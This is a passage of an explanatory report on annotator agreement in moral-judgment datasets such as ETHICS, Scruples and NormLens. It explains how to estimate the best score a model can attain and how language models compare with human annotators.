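The arithmetic implies that any good model will score above human agreement on a dataset like A, but no model should score above the best attainable score on average. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats a score above that limit as a possible sign that the model trained on the test set. Inoshita treats it as a warning that may also point to an estimate that is too low or to a mismatch between references. On a small benchmark, it could also be luck. With 100 items and a limit of 80%, a perfect predictor's score has a standard deviation of 4 points, so 84% would be unremarkable. With 10,000 items, 84% would be very hard to explain by chance.

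## How much people agree in moral datasets

How real annotators divide over a moral benchmark's items determines whether it resembles dataset A or dataset B. Researchers who build moral datasets usually publish some measure of agreement, but they ask annotators different questions and report different statistics. Some also remove the items that people disagree about before anyone scores a model.

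Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes something they did, and the model must classify the act as clearly wrong or not. Some of these items are one or two sentences written by a crowdworker, and others are posts of several paragraphs from a Reddit forum.

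Other datasets record which moral values a text expresses. Three follow Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, had trained undergraduates label 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, did much the same with 16,123 Reddit comments. The third dataset, used to build the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, consists of passages that online workers highlighted in news articles. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, calculated the same agreement statistic for all three.

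The NormLens dataset pairs pictures with actions, such as reading a book while driving. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked five people per pair whether the action was wrong, okay or impossible in that scene. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had annotators decide whether German passages moralize, meaning they use a moral value to back a demand.

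PABAK in the table stands for prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. With two labels it is twice the raw pairwise agreement minus one.

| Dataset | Material and question | Annotators | Labels per item | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short items (Hendrycks and colleagues) | An act in one or two sentences: clearly wrong? | Crowdworkers | 5 | Agreement an item needs to stay in | 4 of 5 |
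| ETHICS, long items | A forum post: was the writer in the wrong? | Forum voters | 100 or more votes | Vote share an item needs to stay in | 95% |
| ETHICS, second labelling | The short items of the test set | Crowdworkers in India | 10 | Their majority label against the ETHICS label | 93.9% |
| Twitter corpus (Hoover and colleagues) | Does the tweet express a given virtue or vice? | Trained undergraduates | 3 to 8 | Fleiss' kappa, by topic and label | −0.10 to 0.64 |
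| Twitter corpus, same labels | As above | As above | As above | PABAK, by topic and label | 0.47 to 0.98 |
| Twitter corpus (Skorski and Landowska) | Does it express a given foundation? | As above | As above | PABAK, by foundation | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Reddit corpus (Skorski and Landowska) | The same question about a comment | Trained undergraduates | 3 to 5 | PABAK, by foundation | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| News passages (Skorski and Landowska) | Which parts of an article reflect a given foundation? | 654 crowdworkers | 1.3 on average | PABAK, by foundation | 0.33 to 0.44 |
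| NormLens (Han and colleagues) | An action in a pictured scene: wrong, okay or impossible? | Crowdworkers | 5, of which about 4.5 remain | Share of unanimous situations | 42% |
| Moralization Corpus (Becker and colleagues) | Does the passage moralize? | Annotators with a background in linguistics | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 |

### Removing contested items

The first two rows give rules for keeping an item, so they set a minimum for agreement instead of measuring it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a benchmark without ambiguous dilemmas, so they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and had new workers relabel every example the first workers wrote. For justice, duties and short commonsense items, they kept an example if at least four of five workers agreed, while a character trait in the virtue part required agreement from all three annotators. In the well-being part, seven workers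 compared events by how pleasant they were, and the researchers kept a set of events if a majority agreed with every comparison in it. For forum posts, they counted the upvotes on comments that gave a clear verdict.

Such a filter raises the agreement figure even when all the items are equally clear. Suppose every candidate item splits the population 80/20 and five people label each one. The panel will be unanimous on 33% of the items and split four to one on 42%, so about three-quarters of the items pass. Pairwise agreement among the labels on those items is 0.78. New annotators labelling the same items would agree at the unfiltered rate of 0.68, because the items that passed are no clearer than the ones that failed. Even items on which people are evenly divided would pass 37.5% of the time, with an agreement of 0.67 among the original labels.

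Some items are more contested than others, so the filter in ETHICS also removes many that divide people. An agreement figure calculated from the remaining labels would reflect both this filtering and luck. New labels avoid the problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues collected some by asking ten workers in India to relabel each short test item. The majority label matched the existing one on 93.9% of items. They suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings, and only some from cultural differences.

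The 93.9% figure measures how often the majority vote of ten Indian annotators matched the benchmark's label, not how often a single annotator did. A vote of six to four counts the same as a unanimous one. If each annotator independently had a 74% chance of matching the label on every item, a majority of ten would still match it about 94% of the time. The figure is good evidence that the labels in ETHICS reflect a widely shared answer, but it doesn't show how many people would disagree with that answer.

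Some researchers remove texts that annotators disagree on because they regard disagreement as a defect in the training data. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) ranked texts by the entropy of their labels, which measures how widely the labels spread over the categories, and removed the highest-ranking texts. A classifier then scored better on the Twitter corpus and slightly better on the Reddit corpus, but no better on the news passages. However, they split the data into training and test sets after removing these texts, so the test set lost its hardest items too, and part of the gain may come from an easier test. They also compared this method with removing texts at random, but that comparison does not rule out this explanation, because random removal leaves the test as hard as before.

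Entropy is also an odd measure of disagreement when a text can have several labels. If three annotators all label a tweet as both harm and cheating, they agree completely, but the entropy is as high as if half the annotators had chosen only harm and the other half only cheating. The filter also removes tweets regardless of why people disagree about them. One example from Mokhberian and colleagues is a tweet welcoming the arrest of six police officers after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died in police custody in Baltimore. They say that its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police action, so removing the tweet as noise would discard a disagreement about values.

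### One corpus, several verdicts

The Twitter corpus shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Hoover and colleagues report both Fleiss' kappa and PABAK for the same labels, and describe agreement as relatively low by kappa but "reasonably high" by PABAK. The raw agreement in the table below is calculated from PABAK. Each of the four rows covers a single topic. The table omits figures for the whole corpus because the published column repeats the Hurricane Sandy values in every row, presumably because of a copying error.

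| Label and topic | Tweets with this majority label | Raw agreement | PABAK | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, Black Lives Matter | 523 of 5,257 | 93.5% | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Fairness, hate speech | 10 of 4,961 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Authority, hate speech | 29 of 4,961 | 78.5% | 0.57 | −0.10 |
| Non-moral, All Lives Matter | 1,744 of 4,424 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Annotators agreed more about fairness in the hate-speech tweets than about loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets when agreement was measured by PABAK, but by kappa their agreement about fairness was barely above chance. The two measures differ because of the prevalence problem. Annotators nearly always agreed that the fairness label was absent, but when one of them used it, the others rarely did. A model that never gave this label would match 99.8% of the majority labels, so neither the kappa of 0.03 nor the PABAK of 0.94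 is a limit on accuracy.

The third row is a reason for caution about attributing low kappas on rare labels to rarity alone, as is sometimes done. Its figures imply that about a third of the hate-speech tweets, some 1,600, received the authority label from exactly one of their three annotators, while only 29 received it from two or more. At least one annotator seems to have understood the label differently from the rest. The negative kappa reflects this disagreement, but a PABAK of 0.57 makes it look like moderate agreement.

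These tweets also show how much the reference label can depend on the rule for combining annotators' labels. Hoover and colleagues count a label if at least half the annotators gave it. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) counts a foundation if at least one annotator chose it. Among the hate-speech tweets, the first rule labels 29 with authority, while the second would label more than 1,500.

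Other papers judge agreement in the same corpus differently. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* calls its PABAK values "relatively medium". *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) calculates Krippendorff's alpha for each foundation and finds low to moderate agreement, with authority, loyalty and purity clearly below the other two. Skorski and Landowska see substantial disagreement in their PABAK values. Their values are lower than most of the original ones, partly because they merge each virtue with its opposing vice, which leaves fewer tweets that clearly lack a given foundation.

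The same effect makes PABAK a poor guide to which values people find hard to recognise. In the Reddit corpus, PABAK is 0.83 for purity and 0.67 for care. But only 323 comments have purity as their majority label, compared with 2,032 for care, so annotators had many more chances to agree that purity was absent. Rarity matters less for the question of whether a text has any moral content, because both answers are common. For that question, Skorski and Landowska give a PABAK of 0.34 for the tweets and 0.38 for the Reddit comments, so two trained annotators agreed about two times in three.

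Agreement also varies by topic. Kappa for whether a tweet was non-moral was 0.57 for tweets about the Baltimore protests and 0.02 for those about All Lives Matter. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, found high kappas in about half of its topics and suggests that those topics are more explicitly moral.

### Judging an act and classifying a text

Annotators of the Twitter and Reddit corpora label what they think a text expresses, while annotators of ETHICS and NormLens judge whether an act is wrong. People with opposite politics may agree that a tweet appeals to loyalty. Disagreement about the tweet may arise even among people with the same values, because one of them reads it as a joke, so low agreement in the Twitter and Reddit corpora is weak evidence that people hold different values.

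Few studies ask the same people both to identify what a text says and to judge it morally, so there is little direct evidence on which task produces more disagreement. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "cancelling", the public shunning of someone for an alleged offence, comes close. Its annotators reached an average alpha of 0.501 on stance and 0.222 on acceptability, which requires a moral judgement. This gap is what we would expect if people agree more easily on what a text says than on whether it is acceptable. However, alpha also depends on how common each label is and on the distance between labels, so we cannot confidently attribute the gap to the type of question.

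Much of the disagreement in NormLens comes from its answer options. Han and colleagues report that annotators diverged on about half of the situations. Annotators were unanimous on 934 situations, used two of the three labels on 1,049, and used all three on 230. But one of the labels is "impossible", which concerns physical possibility more than morality. Only 322 of the two-way splits were between "wrong" and "okay". Adding the 230 three-way splits gives 552 situations, a quarter of the total, in which at least one person called the action wrong and another called it okay. In 397 of the 934 unanimous situations, everyone agreed that the action was impossible, which leaves 537 with a unanimous moral judgment.

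NormLens also filters its data, but it removes individual judgments, whereas ETHICS removes whole items. Annotators explained each judgment, a second worker read the explanation, and Han and colleagues dropped the judgment if that worker did not agree. This removes careless answers, but it may also remove sincere minority views that the second worker did not share, and each dissenting judgment dropped makes a situation look more unanimous. Situations on which annotators split three ways are in the released data but not in the evaluation.

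NormLens counts a model's answer as correct if any annotator gave it, so disagreement among annotators doesn't lower scores as it does when only one answer is accepted. GPT-4, working from a text description of each picture, scored 74.7% on situations where annotators were unanimous and 85.9% where they split between two answers. The second score is higher because a random guess is right two-thirds of the time on the split situations, compared with a third of the time on the unanimous ones.

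An item's length probably matters too, since a long story gives readers more details to weigh differently, but none of these datasets isolates the effect. ETHICS has both short acts and long posts, but crowdworkers wrote the short ones to be clear, and people posted the long ones because they wanted a verdict on a real quarrel. The two kinds also passed different filters. The forum's 95% is a share of upvotes, which people cast after reading one another's comments, so the votes are not independent in the way that five separate labels are.

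### Trained coders and crowds

In the comparison by Skorski and Landowska, the trained students who annotated the Twitter and Reddit corpora agreed much more than the crowd that annotated the news. Training may not be the only reason, because the groups differed in other ways. Trager and colleagues trained 27 students for two months and then chose five to finish the work, partly based on how well they agreed with others. Selecting annotators this way raises agreement, much as filtering items does. The news annotators were recruited to match the American population in gender and political affiliation, while ten of the thirteen Twitter annotators described themselves as liberal to some degree. A more varied group may disagree more, even with good training.

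The news task also differed in that each annotator looked for one randomly assigned foundation per article and highlighted passages that seemed to reflect it, according to Mokhberian and colleagues. If one person was looking for care and another for loyalty, different highlights on the same sentence don't mean they disagreed. The labels also overlap little. Skorski and Landowska count 73,001 labels on 54,867 passages, so at most a third of the passages can have more than one label. They warn that the dataset's PABAK of 1.00 for "any moral content" is unreliable because annotators never marked a passage as free of moral content.

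*Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* draws on six studies of moral content in texts. It reports that traditional coding with trained annotators gave rather low reliability, and that more detailed training hardly changed it. Simple instructions to make quick, intuitive judgments led to acceptable agreement. Hoover and colleagues told their annotators to aim for consistency but not to neglect their own judgment, because training people to agree would hide natural variation in how they read moral language.

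The highest kappa in the table, 0.71 for the Moralization Corpus, comes from two annotators working from a checklist with examples. Three experts later reviewed the test-set passages first labeled as not moralizing, and reversed the labels on 278 of the set's 1,584 passages. Given how common moralizing passages were, a kappa of 0.71 means the first two annotators differed on roughly one passage in ten (worked arithmetic), so they had probably agreed on many of the labels that the experts reversed. When five members of the project judged 150 of the passages, at least four agreed on 79%, and they split three to two on the other 21%.

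### What three to five labels can show

An average over thousands of items can be accurate even if each item has only two or three labels, because the errors on single items cancel out. Estimates for single items are much less certain. Suppose four of five annotators call an act wrong. The best single guess is that 80% of the population would say so. A share of 80% would produce this split 41% of the time, but a share of 60% would produce it 26% of the time, and an even division 16%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the population's share runs from 28% to more than 99%. If every share was equally likely beforehand, there is an 11% chance that most people would not call the act wrong, contrary to the majority label. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way takes about 250 labels.

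When the number of annotators is even, a majority label may have the support of only half of them. In the Twitter corpus, a label counts if at least half the annotators gave it, and most tweets about the 2016 US election had four annotators. Even-sized panels produced nearly 3,000 majority labels on this topic, and 61% of those were ties. A model that leaves out one of these tied labels is marked wrong, even though half the annotators left it out too.

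Three labels per item, the usual number in the Twitter corpus and the minimum in the Reddit corpus, leave a larger gap. Three are too few to distinguish dataset A, where every item splits 80/20, from dataset B, which mixes unanimous and evenly split items. In both datasets, panels of three are expected to be unanimous on 52% of items and split two to one on 48%. Adding more items doesn't help distinguish the datasets, although a model can score much higher on A. Five labels per item are enough, because panels are then expected to split three to two on 26% of the items in A and 40% in B.

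## Estimating the best attainable score from the labels

A statistician can estimate what a perfect predictor would score from the labels of several thousand items, even if each item has only a few. A few labels reveal little about how a population would divide over one item, but the labels of all the items together show how often people agree, lean one way or split evenly, and the estimate is based on that pattern. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) developed such an estimator for moral judgments in *SCRUPLES* and applied it to two datasets of their own.

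### The Scruples datasets

The larger dataset holds 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, usually in a quarrel, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Members reply with a short code for one of five verdicts, and Lourie and colleagues counted 626,714 of these judgments. In the development set, 54% of judgments blame the other person, 30% blame the author, 9% blame nobody, 5% blame everybody and 2% ask for more information. The median anecdote has eight judgments, but some have thousands.

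The smaller dataset has 10,000 pairs of actions, which the researchers took from the titles of the anecdotes and matched at random. Five crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five judged asking a mother to keep her toddler quiet in a library to be less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Each development and test pair has five more labels for measuring human performance.

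Researchers often use human performance as the target for a model, but Lourie and colleagues call it "misleadingly low" when people disagree. A person who labels a divisive anecdote gives their own verdict, which may be the minority one, and few people could say what share of a community would choose each of five labels. Pooling many people's answers would be a fairer comparison, but expensive. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimate the score of an oracle that knows every item's label distribution, which amounts to pooling the answers of infinitely many people. They call this estimate of the best attainable score BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus.

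### How BEST works

Let pᵢ be the unknown label distribution of item i, Nᵢ the number of labels collected for it, and Yᵢ the count of each label. BEST assumes that

Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Nᵢ) and pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α)

The multinomial part treats the annotators as independent random draws from the population. The Dirichlet part describes how label distributions vary from item to item, and its parameter α has one number for each label. With two labels, α = (1, 1) makes every split equally common. Values well below 1 mean that people nearly agree on most items, and large equal values mean that most items split close to evenly.

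The procedure fits α to the whole dataset by choosing the values that make the observed label counts most probable, averaged over all the distributions each item might have. The Dirichlet distribution with this α is the prior for every item. Updating it with an item's own labels gives another Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are α plus the label counts. The procedure then draws a possible pᵢ for every item from these updated distributions, finds the oracle's answers and scores them against the collected labels. It repeats this 2,000 to 10,000 times and averages the scores.

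If four of five annotators label an item "wrong" and the fitted prior is (1, 1), the updated distribution is Dirichlet(5, 2). Its mean share for "wrong" is 5/7, or 0.71, which is closer to an even split than the observed 0.80. The oracle gives the majority label, "wrong", whenever the true share is above one half. The probability of this under Dirichlet(5, 2) is 57/64, so the item adds 0.89 to the expected number of correct answers. A three-to-two item would add 0.66 and a unanimous one 0.98.

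The prior affects these values considerably. If the rest of the dataset suggested that most items split nearly evenly, with a prior of (5, 5), the same four-to-one item would add only 0.79. The Allen Institute for AI's online calculator, *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, accepts datasets as small as two items. For one item with counts of one and three and another with four and none, it returns an accuracy of 0.8878, though four decimal places are hard to justify when the prior is estimated from two items.

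Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated data, for which they could calculate the oracle's true score. On data modelled on the anecdotes, the estimate was off by 0.1% for accuracy and 0.6% for macro F1, the average of each label's F1 score. With three labels per item, the errors rose to 1.1% and 3.1%. When the true prior was a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one, the errors were 1.1% and 0.8%.

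These simulations vary the number of labels and the shape of the prior separately, but the error can be much larger when labels are few and the prior is also badly wrong. With three labels per item, datasets A and B from the earlier arithmetic produce the same counts, so BEST fits the same prior to both and estimates the same accuracy against the majority label, about 0.82 (worked arithmetic). The true values are 0.896 for A, where every item splits 80/20, and 0.68 for B, where items are either unanimous or evenly split.

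### Estimating the limit without a prior

A simpler method works when there are two labels and the reference is one random annotator. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, take the share of the less common label on each item and average it over the dataset. One minus this average is the best attainable accuracy. The method requires no model, prior or access to the items.

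The estimate is unbiased if the shares are exact, but with few labels it overestimates the limit. Five annotators cannot split evenly, so one label always gets a majority, even when the population is evenly divided. On such an item, the label that is less common in the sample has an average share of 0.31, while each label's share in the population is 0.50. The table gives the expected estimates for datasets A and B (worked arithmetic).

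| Labels per item | Estimated limit for A | Estimated limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| True limit | 0.80 | 0.68 |

With five labels per item, the estimate is nearly right for A and 12 points too high for B. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* explains the difference by proving that, as the number of labels m grows, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m on items where people lean clearly one way, but only to 1/√m on evenly split ones. The paper shows that the bias is at most 0.003 for a set of 10,000 everyday photographs with about 50 labels each, because hardly anyone disagrees about them. A benchmark full of moral dilemmas would need far more labels for the same precision.

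### Human, model and BEST scores

Lourie and colleagues compared BEST with people and with the language models of the time. The strongest model was RoBERTa, which they trained on each dataset, both in its usual form and with a modified output layer ("Dirichlet" in the table). All figures are for the test sets, and lower cross-entropy is better.

| | Anecdotes, macro F1 | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Pairs, macro F1 | Pairs, cross-entropy |
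|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| RoBERTa | 0.305 | 1.046 | 0.746 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa, Dirichlet | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

A developer who took the human score as the ceiling would set the target about 22 points too low on the anecdotes, but only four points too low on the pairs. The human score reported for the pairs, 0.804, is probably from the vote of the five extra annotators rather than from an individual. If every split were equally common, one worker would match the majority of five others on about 71% of pairs, and the majority of another five workers would match that majority on about 78% (worked arithmetic). The reported score is closer to the second figure.

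The two BEST figures for the pairs also suggest that splits of opinion of every size are about equally common, unlike in dataset A or dataset B. A prior of (1, 1) with five labels per pair gives an accuracy of 0.844 and a cross-entropy of 0.500, almost exactly the reported 0.846 and 0.498. This inference depends on the Dirichlet assumption, as BEST itself does.

The 0.707 for the anecdotes is not a strict upper bound, because the oracle in BEST always gives the most likely label, and Lourie and colleagues note that this isn't optimal for every metric. Macro F1 gives each of the five labels the same weight, so the request for more information, which makes up only 2% of judgments, counts as much as the verdict against the other person. The best strategy is therefore to guess rare labels more often than their probabilities alone would justify, and a model that did so could beat 0.707 without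 any flaw in the test.

### Later scores on the anecdotes

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models newer than RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, on Scruples anecdotes with ten styles of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.656, with five solved examples and brief reasoning. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 0.59 to 0.60 with their best prompts. On ETHICS, which excludes contested items, the best accuracy was 0.96. Sonnet's F1 on the anecdotes was 0.680, but the limit of 0.707 that Lourie and colleagues report is for macro F1, a different measure, so we can't compare the two to judge how close Sonnet came to the limit.

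An accuracy of 0.656 is also less impressive than it seems. In the original study, a baseline that gives every anecdote the most common label has a macro F1 of 0.161, which implies that the majority verdict is that the other person is at fault in about 67% of the test anecdotes. If Thomas and colleagues' sample has a similar mix, a program that always blamed the other person would have matched or beaten all four models on accuracy.

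None of these scores is above BEST. A score above BEST might well mean that the model had seen the test items, because these anecdotes and their verdicts have been on a public website since 2018 and 2019.

The estimate of the best attainable score could also be too low. For a well-known set of photographs, researchers had estimated the minimum error rate using labels from people who saw only shrunken versions of the pictures. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* points out that the original labels in effect came from people who saw the full-size pictures and had less reason to disagree. An image model then had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum. The same could happen to a moral benchmark if its reference labels came from people who read the full story, but its limit was estimated using labels from people who read a summary.

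### Do the assumptions hold?

BEST treats the votes on an anecdote as independent, but forum members can read existing comments before they reply. The page shows the reply box above the comments, and Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post, which should reduce copying without ruling it out. Copying can make BEST far too high. Suppose a population is evenly divided over a story, but everyone after the first commenter repeats the first verdict. Ten votes would then all agree, and with a prior of (1, 1) BEST would give the oracle a 99.95% chance of matching the majority. But nobody who knew only the story could do better than 50%, because the result depends on who commented first. Real copying is surely weaker than this, and the error is smaller if discussion reliably moves people to the same side, because the final verdict is then predictable.

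The estimator also assumes that the number of labels on an item is unrelated to what the labels are. This is doubtful on a forum, where an outrageous story may attract both more comments and more agreement.

Errors in extracting the verdicts make people look more divided than they are. A program extracted the labels by searching comments for the forum's codes and similar phrases. When the researchers checked a sample of 625 comments by hand, the program's average F1 over the five labels was 92%. It missed 22% of the requests for more information, and 9% of the comments it counted as blaming the author did not. Because the reference labels contain the same errors, BEST is still a fair limit for the benchmark as it stands, but it understates how well a model could predict what the commenters meant.

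BEST also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it does not account for who voted or how sure they were. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of the same forum, describes a post on which 54% of commenters gave the majority verdict. Only 39% of that majority were certain, compared with 90% of the minority. The label distribution shows the near-even split but not the difference in certainty.

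BEST also depends on who the annotators are. For the pairs, Lourie and colleagues screened crowdworkers with a latent-label model, which rates workers by how well they agree with others. If the screening excluded some people with unusual but sincere views, the remaining workers agree more than the public would, and BEST is higher than it would be for the public. The notes published with the *Scruples* code warn that the norms in the data belong to one community and do not represent others, and the limit estimated from those data is specific to that community too.

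### Scoring against the label distribution

Lourie and colleagues recommend that benchmarks with contested items stop scoring single answers and compare the model's predicted distribution with the annotators' labels. One measure for this is cross-entropy:

−Σⱼ sⱼ log qⱼ

where sⱼ is the share of annotators who chose label j and qⱼ the probability the model gave it. Another is *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. With two labels it is simply the difference between the predicted and actual shares for "wrong".

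Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong and 40% do not. The table compares four predictions for this item. The calculations use natural logarithms, as in the Scruples results.

| Predicted share for "wrong" | Expected accuracy against one annotator | Cross-entropy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.984 | 0.30 |
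| 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.848 | 0.39 |

Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks higher, so the last three predictions score the same. A model that answered "wrong" 60% of the time and "not wrong" 40% of the time, in proportion to people's views, would do worse than any of them, with an expected accuracy of 0.52. A model therefore scores best on accuracy by giving the majority answer every time, however divided people are. Cross-entropy and total variation distance are best when the model predicts the true 60/40 split, and get worse as it becomes more confident.

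A perfect distributional score is also unattainable, because the benchmark contains only a sample of the population's views. If the population splits 60/40, a model that predicts exactly that split will have an average total variation distance of 0.17 from the shares among five annotators, 0.09 with twenty and 0.04 with a hundred. A model could achieve a smaller average distance only if it had information about which annotators were sampled.

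The expected cross-entropy of a perfect prediction for this item is 0.673, however many annotators label it. Estimating this minimum from the observed shares in a small sample gives a figure that is too low on average. With five annotators it would average 0.556, which no predictor could reach. BEST corrects for this through its prior, and its figures of 0.742 for the anecdotes and 0.498 for the pairs are estimates of the true minimum.

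By this measure, RoBERTa closed about two-thirds of the gap on the pairs between the 0.693 of a 50/50 guess and the minimum of 0.498. On the anecdotes, always predicting the overall label frequencies would score roughly 1.13, so RoBERTa's 1.030 closed only about a quarter of the gap to the minimum of 0.742 (worked arithmetic).

The modified output layer was meant to separate two meanings of a 50% prediction. Such a prediction can reflect high confidence that half of people would call an act wrong, or uncertainty about whether people would agree that it is wrong or agree that it isn't. An ordinary model gives 0.5 in both cases, while the modified one predicts the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which can distinguish them. The modified layer lowered cross-entropy on both datasets, but an ordinary output layer trained on label shares instead of majority labels did equally well on the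 development sets, with a cross-entropy of 1.027 on the anecdotes and 0.570 on the pairs. The gain therefore seems to come from using all the labels.

Newer models can do worse on cross-entropy because of overconfidence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the Scruples pairs and treated its answer probabilities as predictions of how annotators split. Its cross-entropy was 0.669, barely better than a 50/50 guess and well behind RoBERTa. GPT-4o tended to put about 90% on one of the two answers. If splits of every size are equally common, a model that always gave 90% to the more popular answer would score about 0.65 (worked arithmetic), so GPT-4o may have picked the popular answer most of the time and scored poorly mainly because it was overconfident. Lourie and colleagues had rescaled their models' probabilities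 on the development set to correct overconfidence, a step Senthilkumar and colleagues do not describe.

### How well models predict disagreement

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of human and model verdicts on moral items in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected posts from the same forum as Scruples, dated July to December 2024, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them without the forum's style. They kept only the 7.2% that the model then never recognised as forum posts, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, each "acceptable" or "unacceptable". For each dilemma, they asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as humans had given. They then measured the total variation distance, which here is the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable".

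The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a given age and gender did not help. A panel that mixed the answers of several models had the smallest gap, 0.22. On dilemmas where people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

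Some of this gap is sampling error. With 32 human and 32 model verdicts per dilemma, roughly the average here, a model that drew its verdicts from the same distribution as the humans would still show a gap of about 0.08 overall and 0.10 on evenly split dilemmas (worked arithmetic). The measured gaps are about three times as large. Russo and colleagues report that dilemmas of every degree of consensus were about equally common, so predicting 50/50 for every dilemma would give an average gap of 0.25, the same as the best GPT models.

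Two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. People judged the original posts, but the models judged abstract retellings that may have lost details that affected the verdict. The researchers also asked the models for their own verdict, not for a prediction of how people would split. A person who judged the same dilemma 32 times would probably also give the same answer each time, but might still know that others disagree.

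Studies of other moral questions find the same pattern. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on who should receive a donated kidney and found that models can seem aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Takemoto on dilemmas for self-driving cars, in which larger models matched people's overall preferences but applied them almost without exception, while people's preferences were more graded.

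Evidence from outside morality suggests that how researchers ask a model about disagreement makes a large difference. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions in text and preferences between chatbot answers. One method asked a model directly what share of annotators would choose a label. The other asked ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. On contested items, the direct question came closer to the annotators' actual split in 98% of comparisons, but the repeated question was better at predicting the majority label. Russo and colleagues' method resembles the repeated question, so their models might have done better if asked for the share.

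Ni and colleagues also compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with models built on the same base and trained on human feedback. On contested items, the reasoning models had the smaller gap in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the human-feedback models to reason step by step before answering helped in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause of the reasoning models' larger gaps. In a small sample of outputs, the reasoning models mostly assumed that every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the human-feedback models considered annotators' different backgrounds. Larger models predicted the majority label better, but size helped much less on contested items.

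Much smaller models trained on thousands of human labels often did better than any of the large ones. On contested chatbot preferences, the best small model had a gap of 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best large one. The large models did better on contested hate speech, with a gap of 0.170 against 0.246. The contested sets contain only items on which the minority share was between a third and a half, so a constant forecast of 50% is never off by more than 0.17. The best large models' gaps on the five sets ranged from 0.156 to 0.180, no clear improvement on that forecast.

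A harder test is whether a model can tell contested items from clear ones. Ni and colleagues correlated the label variance each model predicted with the actual variance, using random samples of 1,000 items. Depending on the dataset, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 for the best large models and from 0.02 to 0.55 for the best small trained models. How high these correlations can go is also limited, because a few annotators per item give only a rough measure of how much people disagree. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

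## Models that score at or above human agreement

In two recent studies of moral items, language models scored as well as or better than human annotators. One study counts how often models give the majority label, and the other estimates how often each annotator, human or model, is right. In both, the conclusion depends heavily on which human score the model's score is compared with.

### Matching a majority of three

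In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. They chose short items whose answer seemed to depend on a moral consideration. Three people from a pool of five, with a broadly Central European background, labelled each item. Every question had two possible answers, such as "reasonable" or "unreasonable" for an excuse.

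Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the majority label on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. The annotators' pairwise agreement was 88.1%. The models were compared with the majority of three annotators, while the annotators were compared with each other individually. A majority is usually easier to match than an individual, so the models' higher figures don't show that they are as good as people or better.

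The human figure can be converted to the same footing. When three people answer a yes/no question, they either all agree or split two to one. A unanimous item contributes 1 to pairwise agreement, and a split item contributes 1/3, because one of its three pairs agrees. If u is the share of unanimous items, then

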